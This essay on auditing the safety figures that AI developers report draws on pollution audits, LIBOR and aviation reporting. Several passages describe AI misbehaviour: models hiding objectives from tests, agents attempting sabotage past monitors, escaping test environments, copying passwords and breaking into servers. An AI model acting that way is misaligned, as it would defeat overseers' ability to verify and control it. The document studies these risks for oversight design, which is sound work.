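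The repeat checks also have to work with fewer audits. If the administrator re-examined each of five audits a year with a probability of 20 per cent, it would re-examine none in about a third of years (0.8⁵ = 0.33). It should instead repeat a fifth of the work in every audit. It would have more time to do this than the colleges, which had to return within days because pollution changes. A log will be the same a year later if the company cannot alter it.

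Paying auditors for accuracy is harder. Chimney emissions can be measured, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether AI "led" a piece of research, and an auditor paid to match the second opinion would learn to guess it. As a fairer test, the administrator could work with a few people at the developer to insert 50 false records into a copy of the file, then count how many the auditor finds. If the auditor finds 30, its detection rate is about 60 per cent.

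Pooled funding would not make AI auditors fully independent, because they would still need developers to give them access. According to CNBC, METR took no payment from OpenAI for its report on how the company's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. But METR could not have written the report without OpenAI's cooperation. A developer can punish a critical auditor by inviting a different one next time. An AI code should therefore list the records that every assigned auditor may see.

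The Gujarat findings are strong evidence that letting firms choose and pay their auditors can corrupt the audits, even when a regulator certifies the auditors. The evidence is weaker for AI, where auditors are few, prominent and often partly funded by donors. Auditors with a reputation to lose may be more careful, though Duflo and colleagues point out that reputation has not kept reporting reliable even in concentrated American markets. An AI body could look for the warning signs seen in Gujarat, such as audits priced below the cost of the work they require and repeat checks that nearly always find more problems than the auditor did.

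### How many records to check, and how large a penalty

An auditor cannot read a billion log entries, but a fairly small random sample can reveal widespread falsification. Suppose that 3 per cent of a developer's records are false and that the auditor recognises a false record on sight. The chance that any one record is genuine is 0.97, so the chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one false record is

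1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.95

If 3 per cent of a company's records are false, a perfect auditor will find at least one false record in 95 per cent of random samples of 100. The company's size hardly affects this figure, as long as it has many more than 100 records. An auditor who recognises only 60 per cent of false records will find one in 84 per cent of samples of 100, and needs 165 records to reach 95 per cent. If only 0.5 per cent of the records are false, even a perfect auditor finds one in just 39 per cent of samples of 100, and needs about 600 records to reach 95 per cent. A clean sample of 100 therefore suggests that the false share is probably below 3 per cent, but it is weak evidence that the share is zero.

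A random sample is likely to miss a small number of falsified records, even if they are important. If a developer falsified 20 records out of 100,000, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them only about 2 per cent of the time. Those 20 might come from the test runs that determined whether the developer could release a model. The auditor should therefore examine every record behind a release decision and sample the rest.

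Sampling the developer's list also can't reveal what the developer left off it. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from another source, such as the computing logs, and an auditor could have caught developer A this way. If the logs show 40 runs of a dangerous-capability test and the developer's file contains 30, the auditor should ask about the other ten.

Whether audits deter lying also depends on the penalty. Suppose a false figure lets a company release a model early and earn an extra $100 million. If the chance of an audit is 25 per cent and an audit detects the falsehood 60 per cent of the time, the company's chance of getting caught is 0.25 × 0.60, or 15 per cent. If the company cares only about money, the penalty has to exceed $100 million ÷ 0.15, or about $667 million, to make lying unprofitable on average. That is 6.7 times the gain. If the company also has to give up the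 $100 million when caught, a penalty of about 5.7 times the gain is enough.

| Chance of an audit | Chance that the audit detects the falsehood | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 6.7 |
| 25% | 90% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 90% | 1.1 |

AI developers are so few that an oversight body could audit all five or six of them every year, which a tax office can't do with taxpayers. Annual audits would cut the necessary penalty to 1.7 times the gain, even with mediocre auditors. But frequent audits are not enough if the auditor hides what it finds, as happened in Gujarat, where factories were already audited every year. The detection rate is then close to zero, and no realistic penalty will deter anyone.

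The calculation leaves out some consequences of getting caught, such as lost customers. It also leaves out that people, rather than companies, decide to lie. LIBOR submitters had to learn in training that a knowingly false submission could bring up to seven years in prison. A manager may take the threat of prison more seriously than a fine that shareholders will pay.

### Who picks, pays and accredits AI auditors

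A developer's internal auditors, who work for the company but report to its board, would normally be the first to check its figures. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the technical systems around it, and of the company's decision-making. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because users keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Audits of the technical systems are probably the most useful to an oversight body, since they test whether the logs record what they should.

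Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appeared about every 110 days. At that pace, a developer would release six or seven models between two LIBOR-style external audits. An annual external audit, with internal checks before each release, would suit that pace better. Internal auditors can see secrets that a company would hesitate to show outsiders, but their independence depends on a board that is willing to confront the chief executive.

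In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon endorsed the idea. Embedded evaluators work alongside staff for months and can notice problems that checklists don't cover. CNBC reports that Anthropic will bring in employees of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test safeguards and assess whether Anthropic's models behave in line with human values. Anthropic will pay for this work itself, though it said long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". METR and other nonprofits were discussing pilots that they would fund themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

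Working closely with a company could also make evaluators sympathetic to it. Some psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. The Gujarat results are somewhat reassuring, because the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors visited for three days a year, and an embedded evaluator who shares an office with the staff for a year may find it much harder to write a damaging report. Someone else should therefore conduct the formal audit.

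The proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to audits. It argues that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors whom the companies select. This is slightly overstated, since the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests some models before release, though with the companies' permission.

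| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who accredits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Factory | Factory | Pollution board |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Pollution board |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled standard |
| Nonprofit pilots at Anthropic | Agreement between the two | The nonprofits | No settled standard |
| Proposed clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Fees from developers | Clearinghouse |

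The clearinghouse has two likely weaknesses. The first is that a developer with something to hide could decline to opt in. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits, roughly 30 per cent of the factories filed none in a given year. The second is that the clearinghouse would be under federal control, although the proposal favours private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. An administration that wanted to protect a company could try to influence which auditor the company got. Drawing auditors by public lottery would make this harder.

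States have gone further than Congress. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of the bills, describes the new laws in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. One California law directs a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for auditors. Another creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from conducting AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the California bills, according to CNBC.

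These laws improve on voluntary arrangements such as the White House accord of September 2026, which only encourages companies to use an outside auditor or evaluator. But Gujarat already had certified auditors and compulsory annual audits when its auditors were reporting false figures. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed auditors, told CNBC that auditors who depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". California's working groups could reduce that risk by stopping developers from choosing their own auditors.

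### What auditors may see and whom they may ask

The access an auditor needs depends on the figure being checked. Gomez and colleagues sort information into four kinds: organisation charts and policies; internal reports; interviews and incident records; and logs, code and test results. An auditor who sees only policies can confirm that a company has a rule for counting incidents, but not that anyone follows it.

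| Reported figure | What the auditor needs | What may stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a dangerous-capability test | Every run, with its settings and computing time | Whether the model held back |
| Agent actions that a monitor blocked | Logs and the history of the monitor's settings | How many forbidden actions the monitor missed |
| Share of research that AI led | A sample of work records and the rater's instructions | Work that left no record |
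| Safety's share of computing | Computing logs and the labels on each job | How to count work with two purposes |

Records are often hard to interpret without help from the people who made them. An engineer may know that a missing run crashed, or that a manager asked for it to be removed. Auditors therefore need to talk to staff without a manager present, and staff need to know what they are allowed to tell auditors.

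A dispute at OpenAI shows what can happen when those rules are unclear or contested. CNBC reported in October 2026 that the company had fired three employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. He feared that OpenAI would "cut corners on safety behind closed doors". OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, was committed to embedding them, and already worked closely with independent organisations.

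Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might break a rule on sensitive information by telling an evaluator something useful. Judging whether the dismissals were fair would require the messages and the policy that OpenAI applied. Even if OpenAI was right, the episode could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, and an auditor could not easily tell what they had kept back.

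The LIBOR code required banks to have procedures for staff to report suspicious behaviour and recommended a whistleblowing policy, which could include a confidential way to contact the compliance team. An AI code should be more specific. It could list the subjects that employees may discuss with an assigned auditor without asking permission, and give employees a way to contact the oversight body directly. A developer would have to notify the body's lawyer before disciplining an employee for contact with an auditor. The protection should cover only contact with the auditor and the body, because a company has good reason to punish an employee who sends its model to a stranger.

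### What a passed test cannot establish

Even an honest auditor with full access will sometimes find that the evidence can't support a claim. Developers and regulators increasingly want to know whether a model has hidden objectives, which are aims it pursues while concealing them from its makers. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no test of a model's behaviour can rule out hidden objectives, because a model that hides an objective throughout testing produces the same results as one that has none.

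Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that testing would expose half of such models while the rest would conceal it perfectly. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 5 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.95). Another thousand tests of the same kind would leave it there, because any model they could expose would already have failed.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for other questions. If a model breaks into a computer system during a test, it clearly has that ability. Tests can also measure many kinds of bias and reliability. It is harder to show that something is absent, particularly when the model might recognise the test.

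Auditors could also examine the model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. But deception may be rare in ordinary use. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that reads 100,000 answers will flag nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones and about 1,000 honest ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be correct. Auditors would also need access to the model's weights or internal activity, which Seth and Sankarapu say independent evaluators do not routinely get. They do not think these methods are mature enough to settle the question alone.

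Auditors should state only what they can verify. They can confirm that a developer ran 2,000 tests for deception, reported all of them, and scored them under the agreed rules. They should not sign a statement that the model has no hidden objectives, even if the company's records are complete and accurate.

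## Checking the figures and combining them

A full audit takes months, but the administrator can start checking figures on the day they arrive. It can check whether the parts of a submission add up, and compare each figure with the firm's previous one, other firms' figures and outsiders' measurements. It must also decide whether to publish the figures separately or combine them into one.

### How LIBOR combined the banks' answers

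LIBOR was a trimmed mean, an average taken after dropping the highest and lowest values. For a panel of 16 banks, the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the middle eight.

Suppose the 16 banks submit 5.30, 5.31, 5.32 and so on up to 5.45 per cent. The middle eight run from 5.34 to 5.41 and average 5.375. If the bank at 5.30 wants a higher rate and submits 5.50 instead, its answer still doesn't count, but the order has changed. The 5.34 now belongs to the lowest four and drops out, and the 5.42 takes its place in the middle. LIBOR rises by

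(5.42 − 5.34) / 8 = 0.01

or one basis point. On the $80 billion that the Barclays trader had resetting in March 2006, that was worth about $2 million. A submission of 6.50 would have moved LIBOR by the same amount, whereas a plain average would have risen by 7.5 basis points. Trimming therefore limits what a liar can gain, but one bank can still move the rate. Even a bank that stayed in the middle eight and shaded its answer by one basis point would have moved LIBOR by an eighth of a basis point, worth $250,000 on the same position.

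Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, call it a common misconception that a single bank cannot manipulate a trimmed mean. They took the banks' real submissions for three-month rates on almost 1,900 days between January 2005 and June 2012, raised the lowest one each day to match the highest, and recalculated the trimmed mean. They then repeated this with the lowest two submissions and with the lowest three.

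| Rate | Banks in June 2012 | Average effect of one bank | Average effect of three banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 basis points | 3.47 |
| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| EURIBOR | 43 | 0.17 | about 0.5 |

Rates set by larger panels were much harder to move. Using the median would have reduced the effect by about a third. Picking one submission at random would not have reduced the average effect. The effect also depended on how far apart the banks' submissions were. Three banks could have moved dollar LIBOR by only 0.16 basis points before July 2007, but by 2.15 during the crisis that followed, when banks also had a new reason to lie.

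### When only five firms report

Suppose five AI developers report that AI leads 12, 18, 22, 26 and 40 per cent of their research. Dropping the lowest and highest values leaves 18, 22 and 26, which average 22. The table shows what happens when one developer misreports.

| Reported figures | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 18, 22, 26, 40 (all honest) | 23.6 | 22 | 22 |
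| The fourth developer reports 10 instead of 26 | 20.4 | 17.3 | 18 |
| The fourth developer reports 0 instead of 26 | 18.4 | 17.3 | 18 |
| The fifth developer reports 27 instead of 40 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

When the fourth developer reports 10, the trimmed mean falls by 4.7 points and the plain mean by only 3.2. Trimming discards the false 10, but the 12 then replaces the 26 in the average. That 14-point gap is spread over three values, whereas the gap on the LIBOR panel was 0.08 spread over eight. The trimmed mean moves less than the plain mean only if the fourth developer reports less than about 2.7, and a company that wanted to be believed probably wouldn't report a figure that low. Adding submitters is the best remedy, but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

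The last row shows a worse problem, which is that the developer whose AI leads the most research can hide a third of its figure without moving the trimmed mean. An average suited LIBOR because borrowers and lenders needed one typical rate for their contracts, and a bank with an unusual borrowing cost was a distraction. An average suits AI data less well because the company with the unusual figure may matter most.

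A trimmed mean can also hide a weak safeguard. Suppose five companies test their monitors by planting sabotage attempts, and the monitors catch 95, 93, 92, 90 and 40 per cent. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest figures, is 91.7 per cent. But if agents at each company made 100 real attempts, monitors with those catch rates would miss 90 in total, 60 of them at the company whose 40 per cent was dropped.

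For figures like these, the administrator should publish each company's result if it can. Otherwise it should publish the most worrying value and the number of companies beyond some agreed limit. It should check the most worrying value first, because the developer that submitted it can easily change the published figure. If that developer reports 27 instead of 40, the maximum falls by 13 points. Averages are useful for following the industry, but they need suitable weights. According to ICE's *USD LIBOR Output Statement*, each bank's submission carried equal weight, subject to the trimming. An AI average calculated that way would count a small laboratory as much as one with twenty times its staff.

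### Screens for suspicious submissions

In economics, a "screen" is a statistical check for improbable patterns in ordinary data. Researchers and journalists tried several on LIBOR, with mixed success.

The best-known check compared the borrowing rates that banks submitted with market prices. In spring 2008 the Wall Street Journal looked at what investors paid to insure against a bank's default. A bank whose default was expensive to insure against should also have paid more to borrow, but several banks were submitting rates that seemed too low. The newspaper cautioned that this did not prove the banks were lying. The price of default insurance is also an imperfect guide, because it depends partly on how easily investors can trade the insurance.

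Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues followed up the newspaper's claims in *LIBOR Manipulation?*. They used only the ranking of the insurance prices to check whether riskier banks submitted higher rates, and also compared LIBOR with other short-term rates. Eisl and colleagues summarise the results as showing possible abnormalities but no clear evidence of manipulation. Actual loans would have been a better comparison, but *Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies* (2020) points out that researchers usually have to infer them from payment records, which can be seriously inaccurate, and that during the crisis there were often no loans.

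Other screens tested for submissions that varied too little. Abrantes-Metz and Metz (2012), in *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?*, describe a period of nearly a year when LIBOR was essentially constant and the 16 banks' sealed submissions were virtually unanimous. This could indicate collusion, but banks can also submit the same rate without any agreement. The Federal Reserve kept its target rate at 5.25 per cent from June 2006 to September 2007, which probably explains some of the stability. Abrantes-Metz and Metz accept that a screen can never conclusively prove illegal behaviour.

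A screen works better when it looks for something that only a liar would do. A bank trying to move a trimmed mean gains nothing by going past the point where the calculation would drop its answer, and a bigger lie is easier to detect. Its answers should therefore bunch near the cut-off, and Eisl and colleagues report that Snider and Youle found such bunching. Sudden changes under scrutiny are also suspicious, because an honest bank has no reason to change its answer when a newspaper questions it. The New York Fed's *Recent Concerns Regarding LIBORs credibility* (2008) notes that three-month LIBOR rose by 17 basis points in the two days around the first Wall Street Journal article, the largest such rise since the previous August.

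Later research broadly supported the suspicions. Gandhi, Golez and colleagues (2018), in *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement*, found stronger statistical evidence of manipulation at banks that regulators eventually punished. The evidence disappeared for all banks after investigations began in 2010. But an administrator could not have used this pattern, which covers many years, to identify which bank lied on a particular morning. Banks changed places in the ranking from day to day for ordinary reasons, so a false answer rarely stood out. Eisl and colleagues note that the cases against the banks relied on emails and telephone calls instead of statistical evidence.

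An AI administrator would have far less data. Five developers that each report ten figures a quarter produce 200 figures a year, on ten different subjects, which is too few to find subtle patterns. But a screen that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest figures would raise only ten false alarms a year. The administrator could therefore query anything odd, such as a score just below the level that triggers new safeguards, or a count that changes soon after an auditor's letter.

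### Comparing scores with independent tests

For AI developers, the closest equivalent to a market price is a score from a test run by a third party. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two copied some or all of the scores they gave for rival models from other reports, where the test conditions may have differed.

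Those conditions can matter more than the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a test from the ARC Prize Foundation in which a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and scores higher the fewer moves it needs. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published when the model was released in September 2026, gives scores of 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. The foundation obtained both results itself, but an administrator that received 99.9 from the developer and 62.7 from an outside laboratory might well suspect fraud.

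The difference comes from the harness, the software that controls what information a model receives and retains. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also carries over the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
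|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the better memory and no reasoning effort, Astra scored far higher than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI had already complained about this effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which explains that the official harness made the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, work out each game afresh after every move. Turning on the two memory features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI gains from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the explanation.

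ARC Prize now publishes and labels both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. An overseer assessing whether a model is dangerous should give more weight to the higher score, because an attacker would also use the better tools.

Readers can still confuse the two scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should have been compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness. The improvement is still huge. The administrator should refuse any score reported without its harness and effort setting.

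### Choosing the best of many tries

A developer can also get a flattering score by taking a test many times and publishing only the best result. This became a public controversy at Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score that accounts for each opponent's strength.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many versions of a model in private and released only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the months before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller company with its own models on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the matter too.

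A model's measured score is its true score plus some good or bad luck, so the highest of several scores tends to be the luckiest. Suppose a company tests identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and luck typically moves a result by 10 points in either direction (a standard deviation of 10). On average, the best of two results will be about 1,206, the best of ten about 1,215, and the best of 27 about 1,220, a gain of 20 points with no improvement in the model.

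Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

In their published reply, Arena's organisers objected that the margins of error of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company can exploit this noise by publishing the higher score and withdrawing the other. The organisers had a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated it, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. The organisers said that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000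 votes.

This is roughly what the simple calculation above predicts. The best of 50 copies gains about 22 points if luck moves scores by 10, and about 11 if more votes have reduced that to 5. The organisers also said that the gain disappears as new votes arrive, and that helping companies find their best model is good. Both points are fair, provided the company releases the model it tested and the final score comes from votes cast after the company chose that model.

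Meta released a different version of Llama 4 from the one it had tested. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that an experimental version ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard, and that users noticed the difference when the public version came out. Meta had labelled the tested version experimental, but many people assumed it was the one they would get.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy as of 30 April 2026, deals with some of this. A company that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. If the site first tested a model anonymously, the model's score is "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. The site also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and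 colleagues had asked. But companies may still test several versions in private and see the results, and the policy sets no fixed limit on how many. Singh and colleagues had wanted a limit, perhaps three at a time, and every score published permanently.

Statisticians can correct for luck if they can see all the tries. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), researchers split each benchmark's tasks at random, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. Across 200 splits per benchmark, their correction removed most of the advantage that the winners owed to luck. Hidden tries are much harder to correct for. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) notes that some existing methods need every candidate's score, including those of versions a company discarded.

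The oversight body should therefore make developers report every run of a required test. *TabArena* (2025), which ranks methods for analysing tables of data, similarly makes all attempts to submit a result public. Its maintainers rerun a random sample of the work behind verified results and list unverified results separately. Alternatively, the administrator could let a developer use half of the tasks to choose its best version, then score that version on the other half. For dangerous abilities, developers have an incentive to report low scores instead, so the administrator would have to watch for a developer that reports the lowest of many scores.

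### From a query to a published note

OpenAI's announcement of Astra shows how published figures can change when there is no agreed way to question them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's rate of hallucination (making things up) was 4.2 per cent in the first copy, 2 per cent about three hours later, and 4.2 per cent again the next day. A hacking score for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent, and OpenAI later said it might restore the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Some changes favoured Astra, but others raised the scores of models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

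OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that Astra's system card did not give the number of questions behind the hallucination rate. Without that number, readers can't judge whether the change in the rate was normal variation. With 100 questions, the change would be about two answers, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, it would be 22 answers out of 42, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Sol's rate fell and recovered at the same times as Astra's, so OpenAI may have changed how it scored the answers and then changed back.

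Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores moved so close to a launch. He told Forlini that companies should report what has changed in an assessment when they revise a number. A shared body could make that an obligation, as part of a procedure with five steps:

1. **Query.** The administrator writes to the developer when a figure meets a published trigger, such as a large gap from an independent test or a change after publication. Because the triggers are the same for everyone, a query is not an accusation.
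2. **Explanation.** The developer has perhaps ten working days to supply the model version, harness, effort setting, number of test items and results of all runs.
3. **Rerun.** An outside laboratory repeats the test several times, both in the developer's set-up and in the standard one. If nobody can rerun the figure, as with a count of blocked actions, somebody who did not prepare it recounts from the logs.
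4. **Correction.** The developer replaces a wrong figure, and the administrator recalculates any total or average that used it.
5. **Published note.** The administrator gives the old figure, the new one, the reason for the change and who found the problem.

The rerun matters most, because it can separate causes that look the same from outside.

| Result of the rerun | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
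| The developer's set-up reproduces the score, but the standard one doesn't | Different test conditions | Publish both scores with labels |
| Runs in the developer's set-up vary, and only the best ones reach the score | The developer picked its best run | Publish the average and the number of runs |
| No run comes close | A mistake, a different model or a false figure | Order an audit |

The administrator might be tempted to accept a developer's explanation and skip the rerun, particularly if that developer pays part of its budget. The oversight committee should therefore see a log of every query, including those the administrator dropped. The log should also record who first noticed each error. If journalists comparing old copies of a web page usually noticed the errors first, the administrator's own checks are too weak.

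## Sharing data without exposing secrets or breaking competition law

An administrator that can demand every run of a test and the logs behind every count will soon hold files that competitors and hackers want. Developers will report less if they expect leaks. But if the body keeps everything secret, the public has to trust the administrator instead of the developers.

### Who may see what

Kolt and colleagues propose that companies share details of how they build their models only with governments. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to rival developers and independent experts. The table adapts this idea to a shared body with its own committee and auditors.

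| Data | Public | Committee | Rival developers | Assigned auditor | Governments | Reason for the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Score, set-up and number of runs, once the model is out | Results of every run | Same as the public | Every run, the logs and the test questions | Same as the committee | Secret questions stop working once developers can train on them, and early scores reveal a coming product |
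| Incident reports | Summary without the developer's name, unless outsiders came to harm | Full report without design details | Technical warning | Full report and logs | Serious cases at once | Attackers could use an unrepaired flaw, and bad publicity discourages reporting |
| Computing shares | Each firm's share, as a range, after six months | Exact shares | Same as the public | Job logs and amounts | Exact shares and amounts every quarter | Rivals could infer costs and training plans |
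| Dangerous-capability results | Whether the model crossed a limit, and what safeguards the developer added | Details for members with clearance, the conclusion for the rest | Warning signs and defences | Full results, for auditors with clearance | Full results, to the relevant agency | Details could help someone build a weapon or break into a system |

Committee members would owe a duty of confidentiality, as members of ICE's committees do. Members who work for developers would see only what the table allows rivals to see.

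Safety information and trade secrets overlap. Kolt and colleagues note that a technique for making a model follow its instructions is both a safeguard and a capability competitors would want. They propose limiting what an incident report contains. If one developer's agent escapes from a sealed test environment through a flaw in common software, rivals need to know about the flaw and how to spot the escape, but not the model's design, its training data or how much computing went into it.

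Kolt and colleagues also propose reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. This gives companies a reason to join, but it could leave a small laboratory exposed to a flaw that its larger rivals have already fixed. It would also support the complaint that large companies use safety to keep smaller competitors out. The body could send urgent warnings to every developer able to keep them secure, and reserve routine comparisons for contributors.

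Governments may not be safe recipients either. Kolt and colleagues would look for agencies with good security, technical skill, legal authority and independence, and send results on biology and on hacking to different agencies. Chan and colleagues single out four metrics for confidential reporting to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert oversight, the division of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing.

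American policy already uses several levels of access. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe an executive order that sets up classified tests for frontier models and asks developers to submit models for voluntary review. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft bill from the same month that would give licensed auditors full access to a developer's records, staff and systems, while the public would learn which risks the developer had assessed, what it found and what it did in response. The draft's safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a committee hearing in September, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

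### How aviation keeps reports coming

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a hill, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

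The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting confidential reports in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million, recently at a rate of about 100,000 a year, from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

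Each report has a detachable strip with the sender's name and contact details. NASA's analysts may call the sender with questions. They then date-stamp the strip, return it and keep no record of the name. They remove other identifying details before adding a report to the public database. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

The returned strip is valuable because the FAA may learn of the mistake in some other way, for example from a controller. It will then waive the fine or suspension if the sender can show that:

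- the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the sender learning about it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the sender was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found the sender in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

The FAA can still record the violation. It may not use the NASA report itself as evidence for a penalty unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

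A second programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), has pooled data from airlines since 2007. Aircraft record their speed, height and hundreds of other measurements, and airlines collect reports from their staff. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, analyses these data for more than 40 airlines, which together operate nearly all American airline flights. An airline that has two ground-proximity warnings near an airport may assume they happened by chance. If 30 other airlines each had two there as well, the pooled data would show 62 warnings, which would probably be a sign of a badly designed approach.

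The airlines agreed to use the pooled data only for safety. A board of government and industry representatives oversees the studies. The results do not name airlines, so each airline can compare its own rate of, say, unstable landings only with the industry's rate. FAA rules also prevent the agency from using data from approved flight-monitoring programmes to punish an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The corresponding programmes for staff reports do not cover crime, drug or alcohol use, or intentional falsification.

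American airlines have become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft and training improved at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the reporting programmes contributed. The number of reports sent to NASA is better evidence that people will admit mistakes when they trust the recipient, but it doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary.

### What protection an AI developer could get

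AI developers could receive similar protection for near misses. If a developer reported one within ten days, the oversight body would not penalize the developer for the event, and regulators would agree not to use the report as evidence. The body could still order repairs, and a regulator that found the same facts in the company's logs could still act on them.

If a monitor stops an agent from copying passwords and the company reports the attempt four days later, the protection should apply. If the agent breaks into another company's servers, the developer must still report it, but the event counts as an accident and gets no protection. If a manager deletes the logs of a near miss, both the manager and the company should lose the protection.

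Carelessness is harder to judge for a company than for a pilot. A developer might weaken its monitoring to save money and then call the resulting escape inadvertent. The body could withhold protection if the company had received a warning about the same weakness and not acted on it within, say, 30 days.

The people who receive these reports should not also investigate or discipline developers, which is the same reason NASA took over collecting pilots' reports from the FAA. An oversight body that orders audits would need a separate office or an outside organisation to collect reports of near misses. Removing names would protect a developer less than it protects a pilot because, as Kolt and colleagues warn, readers may recognise a developer from the tests it ran. Limits on how others use a report therefore matter more than anonymity.

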